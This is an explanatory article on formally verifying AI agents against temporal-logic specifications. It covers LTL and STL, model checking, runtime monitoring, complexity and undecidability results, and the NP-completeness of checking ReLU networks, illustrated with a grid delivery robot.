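# Verifying AI agents against formal specifications: limits of computation and the role of explanations

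## What it means to check an agent against a formal specification

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a requirement written in mathematical logic. Engineers routinely use it when designing integrated circuits, and have used it to find bugs and security holes in software. Researchers now apply it to agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe their environment and choose an action. Thermostats, warehouse robots and language models that operate web browsers are all examples. Before switching an agent on, its makers would like to know that it will never do certain things and will eventually do others. Checking this can be intractable, and an agent that learned its behaviour from data has no readable design to reason from. Some researchers hope to ease both problems by using explanations of the agent's behaviour, or by building agents simple enough to read.

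*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced computer science to temporal logic, the logic most often used for such requirements. Earlier work on correctness had concentrated on programs that read an input, compute and stop. Pnueli also wanted to cover operating systems, which run indefinitely and for which halting is a malfunction. His model was general, and he included programs that drive robots among the things it described.

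### Agents, environments and runs

Pnueli's model has a set of states, an initial state, and a relation that pairs each state with the states that may follow it. For an agent, the policy and the environment model together determine which states may follow. The *policy* is the rule, learned or written by hand, that maps what the agent observes to an action. The *environment model* lists the states that can follow a given action in a given state. There may be several, because of chance or because other people and machines are also acting.

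A *run* is a complete sequence of states and actions that the policy and environment can produce together. Let π be the policy, o(s) what the agent observes in state s, and E(s, a) the set of states that may follow action a in state s. A run is then a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … in which aᵢ = π(o(sᵢ)) and sᵢ₊₁ belongs to E(sᵢ, aᵢ) at every step. The state includes the agent's memory, if it has one. A *trace* is the written record of a run.

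A *plan* differs from a policy in that the planner works it out before acting. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions. Some planners instead produce plans that branch ("if the door is shut, go round").

A *specification* is a formula that is true or false of each run. An agent complies if the formula is true of every run it can produce, so the central question is:

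> Given an agent A, an environment model E and a formula φ, does every run of A in E satisfy φ?

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) uses the same three inputs: the agent A, its environment E and the specification φ. The answer is "yes" if every run of A in E satisfies φ, and "no" if even one run does not.

The answer depends on how well E models the real environment. Designers often choose an over-approximate model, which allows everything the real environment can do and more. A "yes" then also holds in the real environment, but a "no" may be based on a run that could never happen there. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a car in rush-hour traffic. Even listing the relevant variables may be impossible, and a model permissive enough to cover all real behaviour would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless.

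### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries a parcel across a grid of twelve cells. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays where it is.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | permit desk |
| Row 2 | | hazard | | |
| Row 1 | start | | locked room | delivery point |

The robot receives a permit when it reaches the permit desk and hands over the parcel when it reaches the delivery point. A state consists of the robot's cell, whether it has the permit, and whether it has delivered the parcel. With 12 cells and two yes-or-no facts, there are 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations.

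Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the rules for this robot. It combines atomic propositions such as *hazard*, each true or false in any given state, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and temporal operators. G p ("always") is true if p holds now and in all later states. F p ("eventually") is true if p holds now or in some later state. p U q ("until") is true if q holds now or later and p holds in every state before that. *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023) notes that "until" and a "next" operator are enough to define the other temporal operators. Many authors write □ for G and ◇ for F.

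| Name | In English | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rule | The robot never enters the hazard cell. | G ¬hazard |
| Delivery rule | The robot eventually delivers the parcel. | F delivered |
| Permit rule | The robot does not enter the locked room before it has a permit. | ¬room W permit |

The W in the permit rule means "weak until". *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, gives p W q as G p ∨ (p U q), which means that either p holds until q does, or p holds forever. With the ordinary U, the robot would have to obtain a permit on every run, even one that never goes near the room. The catalogue lists all three rules as standard patterns, called absence, existence and precedence. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) combines the first two in the formula G ¬bomb ∧ F goal and tests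 agents with learned policies against it on a grid.

One complying run is up, up, right, right, down, right, down, after which the robot stays at the delivery point forever. This run avoids the hazard and delivers on the seventh move. The robot never collects a permit, but it doesn't need one because it never enters the locked room. The shorter run of right, right, right also avoids the hazard and delivers on the third move, but it violates the specification because its second move takes the robot into the locked room without a permit.

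So far every move has worked as intended. The robot in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has the same five actions on a "slippery" grid, where a move succeeds with probability 85% and otherwise sends the robot to a random cell in its neighbourhood. If the delivery robot can slip in the same way, no policy that can deliver satisfies the specification, because every route crosses column 2 beside the hazard and in some possible run the robot slips into the hazard.

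Requiring an agent to comply with a specification on every run is a strict standard, sometimes oddly so. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes an agent on a 5 × 5 grid that must visit two regions again and again while avoiding a third. No policy achieves this on every run, because every attempt to move could fail, but some policy achieves it with probability 1. Complying on every run and complying with probability 1 are therefore different requirements, and anyone reporting a verification result has to state which one was checked.

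LTL puts events in order but does not measure the time between them. Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time intervals to the operators and allows comparisons between numbers. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, use it for requirements on electrical signals. In one of their examples, whenever a trigger rises, a signal must fall below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. For the delivery robot, let d be its distance in metres from the delivery point and measure time in seconds. The formula

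F[0,120] (d < 0.5)

is true if the robot comes within half a metre of the delivery point no later than 120 seconds after it starts.

### Safety, liveness and counterexamples

The hazard rule is a *safety* requirement, meaning that something bad never happens. The delivery rule is a *liveness* requirement, meaning that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes these definitions precise. It treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and makes a finite run infinite by repeating its last state.

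- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation satisfies P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P.

By this test the permit rule is also a safety property, because nothing the robot does later can undo an early entry. The STL deadline is a safety property too, even though it requires something good to happen, because the violation is final if the robot has not arrived after 120 seconds. Without the deadline, the requirement would be a liveness property, and a violation would never become final at any particular moment. Even a flat battery would not make it final, because the definition of liveness covers all sequences of states, including ones the robot could not carry out.

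Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The strong formula ¬room U permit, for instance, splits into the permit rule and F permit. The two kinds of property need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the robot on the long route, "the robot is on one of the route's eight cells" is enough, since neither the hazard nor the locked room is among them. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so forever, such as the number of moves left, which goes from seven to zero.

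A specification usually needs liveness properties as well as safety properties because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. For example, a robot that never leaves its starting cell obeys both the hazard rule and the permit rule.

A *counterexample* is an input or run that violates the specification. A finite part of a run is enough to show that a safety property is violated, while a violation of a liveness property is infinite (Tripakis, 2019, *Formal Specification*, lecture slides). In a model with finitely many states, any infinite run must return to a state it has already visited, so an infinite violation can be described as a repeating loop. For example, a robot that moves forever between the start and the cell above it violates the delivery rule, and those two cells with the instruction "repeat" describe the whole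 violation.

Counterexamples can also be used for planning. *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* uses a model checker to test the claim that a robot never reaches a state with certain desired features. Each counterexample is a path the robot can take to such a state.

### What each kind of check can conclude

*Verification* means establishing that a system satisfies a given specification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) uses a broad definition from the engineering body IEEE that includes testing. Theorems about the difficulty of verification concern the stricter goal of determining whether every run of a system satisfies the specification. The two main methods for this are theorem proving, in which a person constructs a proof, often with the help of software, and *model checking*, in which an algorithm checks every run of a modelled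 system, usually one with finitely many states.

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a system that violates the property, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "yes" is complete. Practical tools are often sound but incomplete, so "unknown" or a timeout is a normal result and not evidence of a violation. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models and report that no approach is sound and complete while also handling large problems, formalizing the requirement faithfully, and keeping the agent useful.

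*Testing* runs the system on a finite set of cases. A failed test proves that the system violates the specification, but a pass covers only the case tested. If the delivery robot's moves are exact and its policy depends only on the current state, it has a single run, and one test that continues until a state repeats shows whether it follows all three rules. On the slippery grid, the robot has infinitely many possible runs, so a thousand passes still leave others unchecked.

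A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a run against a specification during the run. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues write in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that this gives precise information about one execution but has limited coverage. Because the monitor sees only a finite beginning of the run, Leucker and Schallhart argue that it needs three verdicts. It should output "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A monitor can output "false" for the hazard rule but never "true", because the next step might always violate the rule. The reverse holds for the delivery rule. For the permit rule, the monitor can output either verdict, depending on whether the permit or the room comes first.

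When the robot takes the long way round, delivers and parks, a monitor can confirm the delivery rule but is still inconclusive on the other two. A model checker would confirm all three, because it can use the robot's policy to establish that the robot will stay parked. But the monitor observes the real robot and needs no model of it. Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring even for systems already proved correct, since the implementation may behave differently from the model.

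Some researchers avoid the third verdict by treating a run as finished when it stops. Dantas and colleagues judge plans this way, using a version of LTL for finite traces. The formula F delivered is then false for a trace that ends without a delivery.

*Validation* means establishing that the specification, or the system, does what people intend. Proof cannot replace it. For example, a robot that delivers in ten years' time satisfies the delivery rule, and the hazard rule does not protect against a hazard missing from the map. People also misread formulas, and machine translation has not yet solved this problem. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated English descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. This is one benchmark, and the survey gives its lowest grade of certainty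 to seven of its nine main claims. But a verifier checks a requirement as written, so a positive result does not show that the requirement was translated correctly.

### How hard a check can be

Theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. For verification, the input is the description of the agent, the environment and the formula.

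- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Theorists treat this as the rough boundary of what is practical.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take far longer.
- coNP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short proof. Compliance often has this form, since a short violating run proves that the agent does not comply, while a "yes" has no obvious short proof.
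- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes P, NP and coNP.
- NEXP is like NP except that the proof of a "yes", and the time to check it, may be exponential in the input size.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Nearly all theorists believe that the hardest problems in NP, coNP and PSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. The hardest problems in NEXP have been proved to have none.

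A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can give the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is whether an arbitrary program will ever halt.

Leucker and Schallhart illustrate the gap between checking one run and checking all of them with two questions about nondeterministic finite automata, which are simple machines that accept or reject sequences. Deciding whether an automaton accepts a given sequence is in P, while deciding whether it accepts every sequence that another automaton accepts, the kind of question central to model checking, is PSPACE-complete.

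Hardness results describe the worst case. If a problem is hard, then under standard assumptions about complexity classes, no algorithm is fast on all inputs, but some algorithm may still be fast on the inputs engineers care about. Hardness results also describe how running time grows with input size, so they don't rule out checking a robot with 48 states. Similarly, undecidability rules out a general method for a whole class of agents, but not a proof about a particular agent in that class.

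### Interpretable policies and explanations

An *interpretable policy* is one that people are meant to read directly, such as a small decision tree. The long route above can be written as a few rules: in column 1 below row 3, go up; in row 3 left of column 3, go right; and so on to the delivery point. These rules control the robot, so a proof about them is a proof about the robot's choices.

An *explanation* is an account of why a system acts as it does, given to a person or to another program. It is often produced after the system has acted. Suppose a neural network drives the robot and separate software adds the comment "it went up because the room is locked". The comment may be accurate, but it is not part of the policy, so the network might go up for some other reason and enter the room tomorrow.

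An explanation could help to confirm that an agent meets its specification in two ways. First, it could make a machine proof require less computation by giving the verifier something smaller or better organised to work on. Seshia and colleagues suggest that a learning system would be considerably easier to model if its explanations suited the modelling languages of formal methods. Second, it could let a person judge whether the agent complies. The same paper proposes translating the assumptions behind a guarantee into terms an operator can understand, so that the system can explain why it may be unable to meet its specification. If a machine proof relies on an explanation, somebody has to establish that the explanation matches the agent's policy on every input the proof covers. A person's judgement also depends on whether they draw the right conclusion from the explanation.

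## How the specification makes checking hard

The amount of computation a machine proof needs depends on the specification and on the system, meaning the agent together with its environment. Some specifications make the check intractable on a system with a few dozen states, even if the policy is just a table listing an action for every state.

### How a model checker works

A system may have infinitely many runs, so a model checker cannot check each one. Instead, the standard method for LTL is to search for a run that violates the specification.

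1. Negate the formula φ. A run violates φ exactly when it satisfies ¬φ.
2. Translate ¬φ into a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. Some of its states are "accepting". The automaton accepts an infinite run if it can read the run while passing through accepting states infinitely often.
3. Combine the automaton with the system. Each state of the combination is a pair, made of one system state and one automaton state, and the two halves move together.
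4. Search the reachable pairs for a loop that contains an accepting state. The path to such a loop, followed by the loop itself, is a counterexample. If no such loop exists, every run satisfies φ.

The delivery robot's permit rule is ¬room W permit. Its negation is ¬permit U (room ∧ ¬permit), meaning that the robot enters the locked room without ever having had a permit. A two-state automaton can recognise this. It stays in "watching" while the robot has neither entered the room nor received a permit. If the robot enters the room first, the automaton moves to the accepting state "violated" and stays there. If the permit comes first, the automaton has no move left and rejects the run.

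On the short run (right, right, right), the pairs are (start, watching), (column 2, watching), (locked room, violated) and (delivery point, violated). The robot then stays there, so the last pair repeats forever. This loop contains an accepting state, so the checker reports a counterexample. On the long route, the automaton never leaves "watching", so the checker finds no such loop. Since the system has 48 states and the automaton has two, the search covers at most 96 pairs.

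Longer formulas can need far larger automata. In the usual translation from formula to automaton, each automaton state records which parts of the formula must be true from the current moment on. A formula with m parts has 2ᵐ possible sets of parts, so the number of automaton states can be exponential in the length of the formula. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) point out in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* that the method's complexity comes from this growth, and that everything after the translation is easy. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Complexity and correctness* give the total time as proportional to |TS| · 2^|φ|, where |TS| is the size of the system's state graph and |φ| is the length of the formula. Adding a single symbol to the formula may therefore increase the time as much as doubling the size of the graph.

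The search needs much less memory than time, because it can generate pairs as it reaches them without storing the whole automaton. Polynomial memory is then enough. *Computational Complexity of Standpoint LTL* (2024) uses the same technique to get the same memory bound for part of a logic that adds the standpoints of different parties to LTL. The model checker SPIN also generates pairs on demand, so it can find a violation before it has built the whole automaton.

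### State explosion

Engineers usually describe a system by its variables rather than writing out its state graph, and n yes-or-no variables can describe up to 2ⁿ states. The delivery robot has 48 states with one parcel. With twenty parcels, each either delivered or not, it has 12 × 2 × 2²⁰ = 25,165,824 states. Adding nineteen variables to the description makes the graph more than half a million times larger, a problem researchers call *state explosion*.

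*Complexity Results for Model Checking* (Cheng, 1995) studies systems whose state space may be exponentially larger than their description. Checking formulas whose only temporal operators are "always" and "eventually" is coNP-complete when the system is given as an explicit graph, but PSPACE-complete when it is given as a compact description. The latter result holds even for a single fixed formula such as the hazard rule, in which case the difficulty comes entirely from the system.

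Model checkers often store sets of states in compressed form, for example as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs that encode yes-or-no functions of many variables. Compression can work very well on particular systems, but *The size of BDDs and other data structures in temporal logics* proves that no data structure of polynomial size can represent the valid initial states for all models and formulas while allowing a state to be looked up in polynomial time. A better format therefore could not remove the exponential growth seen with BDDs.

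### A small graph with a hard rule

Sistla and Clarke (1985), in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics*, proved that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. They also proved a simpler hardness result, by a translation from the satisfiability problem. That problem starts from a list of clauses, each offering alternatives such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. It is NP-complete when clauses have three alternatives. Two are enough to show how the translation works:

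- c₁: x₁ or x₂
- c₂: not x₁ or x₃
- c₃: not x₂ or not x₃

Suppose a robot passes three forks in a row and then parks. At each fork, a traffic controller sends it left or right. Left at the first fork means x₁ is true, and right means x₁ is false. The other two forks set x₂ and x₃ in the same way. Each branch is labelled with the clauses that its truth value satisfies.

| Fork | Left (true) | Right (false) |
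|---|---|---|
| x₁ | c₁ | c₂ |
| x₂ | c₁ | c₃ |
| x₃ | c₂ | c₃ |

The rule is that no run may collect all three labels:

¬(F c₁ ∧ F c₂ ∧ F c₃)

Every run corresponds to an assignment, and the labels it collects are the clauses that the assignment satisfies. The rule therefore fails exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. Of the eight possible runs, left-right-left and right-left-right collect all three labels, and each of the other six misses one. If we add the clauses "not x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ or not x₂", with their labels, and forbid collecting all five, then every run complies because no assignment satisfies all five clauses.

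A computer can do this translation quickly for any number of variables and clauses, so a fast algorithm for checking such rules would also solve satisfiability quickly. The check is therefore coNP-hard. Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues (2008) note in *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* that Sistla and Clarke needed only the operators "eventually" and "and" to express that a run collects every label.

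With 30 variables, the graph has only 62 states: a start, two branches at each fork and a parking place. But to decide whether a run has collected all of k labels, an automaton must keep track of which ones the run has collected so far, and there are 2ᵏ possible sets. For k = 30 that is about a billion sets, which a computer can still work through, but for k = 60 it is about 10¹⁸.

A better-designed automaton cannot avoid this. Suppose an automaton could be in the same state after two different sets of labels, the first containing a label that the second lacks. A continuation that supplies exactly the labels missing from the first set would complete the first set but not the second, yet the automaton would accept in both cases.

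The rule can also be written as G ¬c₁ ∨ … ∨ G ¬cₖ. Each part is as simple as the hazard rule, and the difficulty comes from the "or". If the parts were joined by "and", the rule would forbid every label, and a checker could check each part separately, because all runs satisfy a conjunction exactly when all runs satisfy each part. For 30 labels on the 62-state graph, this would produce at most 30 × 2 × 62 = 3,720 pairs. The version with "or" can produce up to 62 × 2³⁰ pairs, or about 67 billion. A checker cannot check its parts separately, because different runs may comply in different ways. In the three-fork example, left-left-left avoids c₃ and right-right-right avoids c₁, but the runs that comply do not all avoid the same label.

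Bauland and colleagues classified almost all combinations of temporal and logical operators in this way. They ask whether some run satisfies a formula, so their results have to be reversed for compliance. The reversed results show that rules built only from "always", "eventually" and "and" are easy to check, even when the operators are nested. One such rule is GF start ∧ GF delivery, which requires a robot to keep returning to both places.

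Allowing "until" raises the difficulty of checking from coNP to PSPACE. Demri and Schnoebelen show why by translating formulas such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that …" into checking problems. They add paths back to earlier forks, so that one infinite run can pass through the same fork repeatedly and take a different branch each time. A condition containing "until" forces the run to take both branches for each "for every" variable before it returns to an earlier fork, so a single run covers a whole set of assignments. Some run meets all the conditions exactly when the original formula is true, and deciding the truth of such formulas is PSPACE-complete.

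### Rules that contradict each other

Checking rules one at a time does not reveal whether any agent could satisfy them all. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, give two STL requirements for a railway system, where a is an angle:

- G[3,50] F[5,20] (a ≥ 80)
- G[10,60] (a ≥ 80 → G[20,40] (a < 60))

The first requirement is that for every time t from 3 to 50, the angle must reach 80 at some point between t + 5 and t + 20. The second is that whenever the angle is at least 80 at a time t from 10 to 60, it must stay below 60 from t + 20 to t + 40.

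No signal satisfies both requirements. The first, applied at t = 5, requires the angle to be at least 80 at some time s between 10 and 25. The second then requires it to stay below 60 from s + 20 to s + 40. But the first, applied at t = s + 15, requires it to reach 80 between s + 20 and s + 35, when the second requires it to be below 60.

An engineer who missed the conflict could spend a long time looking for the fault in the agent. Finding such conflicts automatically is hard. Deciding whether any run could satisfy an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. Melani and colleagues cite a result that the same problem is EXPSPACE-complete for STL with bounded intervals, so it may require exponential memory. A few digits in an interval can stand for thousands of time steps, and a common method creates new variables for each step. Their own method skips steps at which no new constraint applies, and was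 faster than existing methods in many of their tests.

### How the cost depends on the question

So far the question has been whether every run of a finite system satisfies an LTL formula. Other questions about the same formula can be much easier or harder to answer. In the table, the system is given as an explicit graph, and *doubly exponential* time means roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n.

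| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Does one finite trace satisfy the formula? | polynomial time |
| Do all runs of a finite system satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a fixed policy satisfy it with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does every possible policy satisfy it with probability 1? | complete for doubly exponential time |
| Can some agent satisfy it whatever the environment does? | complete for doubly exponential time |
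| Can an agent with partial observations satisfy it with more than a given probability? | undecidable |

To check one finite trace, a program fills in a table with a row for each part of the formula and a column for each state of the trace, working backwards from the end. "Eventually p" is true at a state if p is true there or if "eventually p" is true at the next state. "Until" works in a similar way. The rule with 30 labels has 90 parts, counting each label and each operator, and a run through the 30 forks has 32 distinct states. The table has 2,880 entries, whereas checking all runs might involve billions of pairs. Checking one trace takes so little computation that it is also practical for recorded runs of agents too complicated to model, including agents built on language models.

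If the policy is fixed and the environment model gives probabilities, the system is a *Markov chain*, in which each transition between states has a known probability. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) showed that checking whether the chain satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 takes time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the size of the formula. Including probabilities therefore adds little to the worst-case running time.

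A *Markov decision process* leaves the choice of action open and gives the probabilities of the next states for each choice. A developer whose agent is still learning might want a guarantee that holds for every policy the agent could learn. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that checking such a guarantee can take doubly exponential time. In ordinary model checking, the automaton may guess, for example, that a certain label will never appear again, because one correct guess is enough to reveal a violating run. In a decision process, random events after the guess can make it right for some outcomes and wrong for others. The standard solution is to convert the automaton into one that never guesses, which can make it exponentially larger again.

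In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe the same method for policies learned by trial and error. They warn that combining the decision process with the automaton can produce a system exponentially larger than the original, which makes the check intractable for systems with many variables or long time horizons. If the policy is a neural network, reasoning about the network takes additional computation.

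*Synthesis* constructs an agent from the specification instead of checking a finished one. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, considered an agent that must satisfy an LTL formula whatever inputs it receives. Deciding whether such an agent exists is complete for doubly exponential time. The problem resembles a game because the agent must commit to each action before receiving the environment's next input. If synthesis succeeds, the agent complies with the specification, provided that the environment model is right. If it fails, as it would for the delivery robot on the slippery grid, no complying agent exists for that model.

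An agent with partial observations may see the same thing in two different states. A robot without a position sensor, for instance, must estimate where it is from its past moves and observations. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such an agent can reach a goal with more than a given probability when the number of steps is unlimited. This holds even for a requirement as simple as F delivered. The environment has finitely many states, but there is no limit on how much of its history the agent may need.

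This result concerns whether a suitable policy exists. If the policy is fixed and has finite memory, the agent and environment form a finite Markov chain, and the check is decidable. Partial observability therefore makes it much harder to find an agent that complies than to check an existing one.

### Checking a plan and finding one

The same gap exists for agents that plan before they act. If every action has exactly one outcome, a plan without branches produces a single trace. To check the delivery robot's seven-move plan, a program simulates the moves, obtains eight states and fills in the table for each rule. The simulation avoids state explosion because it visits only the states on the plan's path. Even with twenty parcels in the warehouse, the program would not have to build the graph of 25 million states.

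Finding a plan is harder, even on a small explicit graph. If the robot could choose which way to go at each fork, a plan that collects every label would solve the satisfiability problem, so finding one is NP-hard. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that if variables describe the environment compactly, deciding whether any plan reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete.

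A valid plan can also be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs has a short description, but its shortest solution takes 2³⁰ − 1 moves, or more than a billion. Checking a plan is fast relative to the plan's length, but that length may be exponential in the size of the problem. Bauland and colleagues found a similar result for formulas with "until", where some small graphs and formulas have satisfying runs but none of polynomial length.

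Checking a plan also becomes hard once actions can have several outcomes. Suppose the plan is "go forward thirty times" and the traffic controller chooses the branch at each fork. This one plan has 2³⁰ possible runs, and checking that none of them collects every label is the same coNP-hard problem as before. A planner can make a plan easier to check by supplying reasons, such as an invariant, along with the actions. The checker can then confirm the invariant step by step instead of following each run.

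### Short formulas in practice

Engineers used LTL model checkers successfully long before anyone could explain why they rarely ran into the worst case. Demri and Schnoebelen set out to test the usual explanation, that practical specifications combine many simple requirements. They report that even large specifications often nest temporal operators at most two deep, or three with fairness conditions (for example, that no aisle stays blocked forever).

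Their theorems do not support the explanation. With "until", checking is PSPACE-complete even when operators are nested only two deep. Without nesting, it is still coNP-complete, as the label rule illustrates. Limiting the vocabulary doesn't help much either. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) gives a new proof that formulas with a single atomic proposition can be as hard to check as LTL in general. Demri and Schnoebelen's proof of this result replaces each state with a series of states in which the single proposition encodes the values of all the original ones.

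Checking becomes easy if both the depth of nesting and the number of propositions have fixed limits, because only finitely many formulas then differ in meaning. But that number can be very large. Even without temporal operators, three propositions allow 2⁸ = 256 formulas with different meanings, and five allow more than four billion. Demri and Schnoebelen conclude that several natural explanations for the success of model checking are insufficient, and suggest studying restrictions on the systems, or the average difficulty instead of the worst case.

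An engineer usually checks one particular formula, whose automaton has a fixed size, so the work grows only linearly with the size of the state graph. The automata for the negated hazard, delivery and permit rules need two states, one state and two states respectively. Checking the three rules separately on the delivery robot involves at most 48 × 5 = 240 pairs, and a fourth rule whose negation needs at most two states would add at most 96 more. An engineer can translate a rule before the agent exists to see how large its automaton is, and can often replace a rule that needs a large automaton with several rules that need smaller ones and together imply the original.

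## How a neural network makes checking hard

Suppose a neural network drives the delivery robot. It receives the robot's two coordinates in metres, plus a 1 if the robot has a permit and a 0 if not, and it scores each of the five actions. The robot takes the action with the highest score. A program can find the action for any one position by running the network, but a single cell of the grid now contains infinitely many positions. Checking what the network does across one cell is a hard problem even when the specification has no temporal operators.

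### A single decision

The cell in row 1, column 2 is next to the locked room. If cells are one metre wide, a robot in that cell has a first coordinate between 1 and 2 and a second coordinate between 0 and 1. A verifier can check whether the network gives "right" the highest score at any position in this box when the permit input is 0. If it doesn't, the network never sends the robot from that cell into the room without a permit. This *single-decision check* covers a whole set of inputs but ignores what happens after the action.

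In a *ReLU network*, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs that number. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input. A verifier that guesses which units are on therefore only has to solve a set of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time. Checking is hard because the number of possible guesses can grow exponentially with the number of units.

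*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a small network with one input x and two units that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x). For inputs from 1 to 2, the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so there is one linear case. For inputs from −1 to 1, both units are undecided, meaning each is on for some inputs and off for others, so there are four on/off patterns to consider. In general, m undecided units give up to 2ᵐ linear cases. The aircraft controllers studied in the paper have 300 units each, so if all of them were undecided, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

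### Why the check is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues argued that, unless P equals NP, no method is fast on every network, even one that avoids going through all these cases. They did this by translating the satisfiability problem into a question about a network. The three clauses from the forks in the previous section show how the translation works: c₁ is "x₁ or x₂", c₂ is "not x₁ or x₃" and c₃ is "not x₂ or not x₃".

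Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" becomes 1 − x. For each clause, the network adds up the values of the alternatives to get a sum s, and then computes

1 − max(0, 1 − s).

If one or more alternatives are true, s is at least 1 and the result is exactly 1. If none is true, the result is 0. The network's output is the sum of these results over all clauses, and the forbidden output is 3.

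| x₁, x₂, x₃ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first three rows are correct, since the network produces the forbidden output only when the assignment satisfies every clause. The last row is a problem because inputs of ½ make every clause "half true" twice over, which counts as true. This would happen even with the two extra clauses that made the puzzle unsolvable, so the network would produce the forbidden output even though no assignment satisfies every clause.

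The verifier cannot restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, because it describes allowed inputs by linear inequalities, and any such description that allows both 0 and 1 also allows everything in between. The network itself therefore has to detect the intermediate values. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass this test.

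Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the claim is wrong. With ε = 0.1, an input of ½ gives 0, which passes. In fact every input from 0 to 1 passes. They replaced the test with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and required the result to be exactly 0. This expression is the distance from x to ½, minus ½, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired the test, in a different way, in a later version of their paper.

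The other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. NP requires a short proof for every "yes", and Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input itself, since anyone can run the network on it. But that input consists of real numbers, and they did not show that at least one violating input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern as the proof. It takes one bit per unit and reduces the question to linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If such inequalities have a solution, a standard theorem guarantees one that can be written in polynomially many digits. This gives the missing bound on the length of the input.

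Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates the specification is therefore NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues had said. Deciding whether the network complies, meaning that no such input exists, is coNP-complete.

### Simple networks are hard too

The network in this proof has several layers and separate outputs for the tests on its inputs. Sälzer and Lange proved that checking is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their network has two units for each variable and one for each clause. The two units for a variable x together contribute |x − ½|, which is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when x is 0 or 1. Each clause unit subtracts 1 if the inputs are 0s and 1s and violate its clause. With n variables, the output is n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and the assignment satisfies all the clauses.

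For the three forks, this network has nine hidden units and the forbidden output is 1.5. The inputs 1, 0, 1 give 1.5 because they satisfy every clause. The inputs 1, 1, 1 give 0.5 because they violate c₃, and three inputs of ½ give 0. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 600 hidden units.

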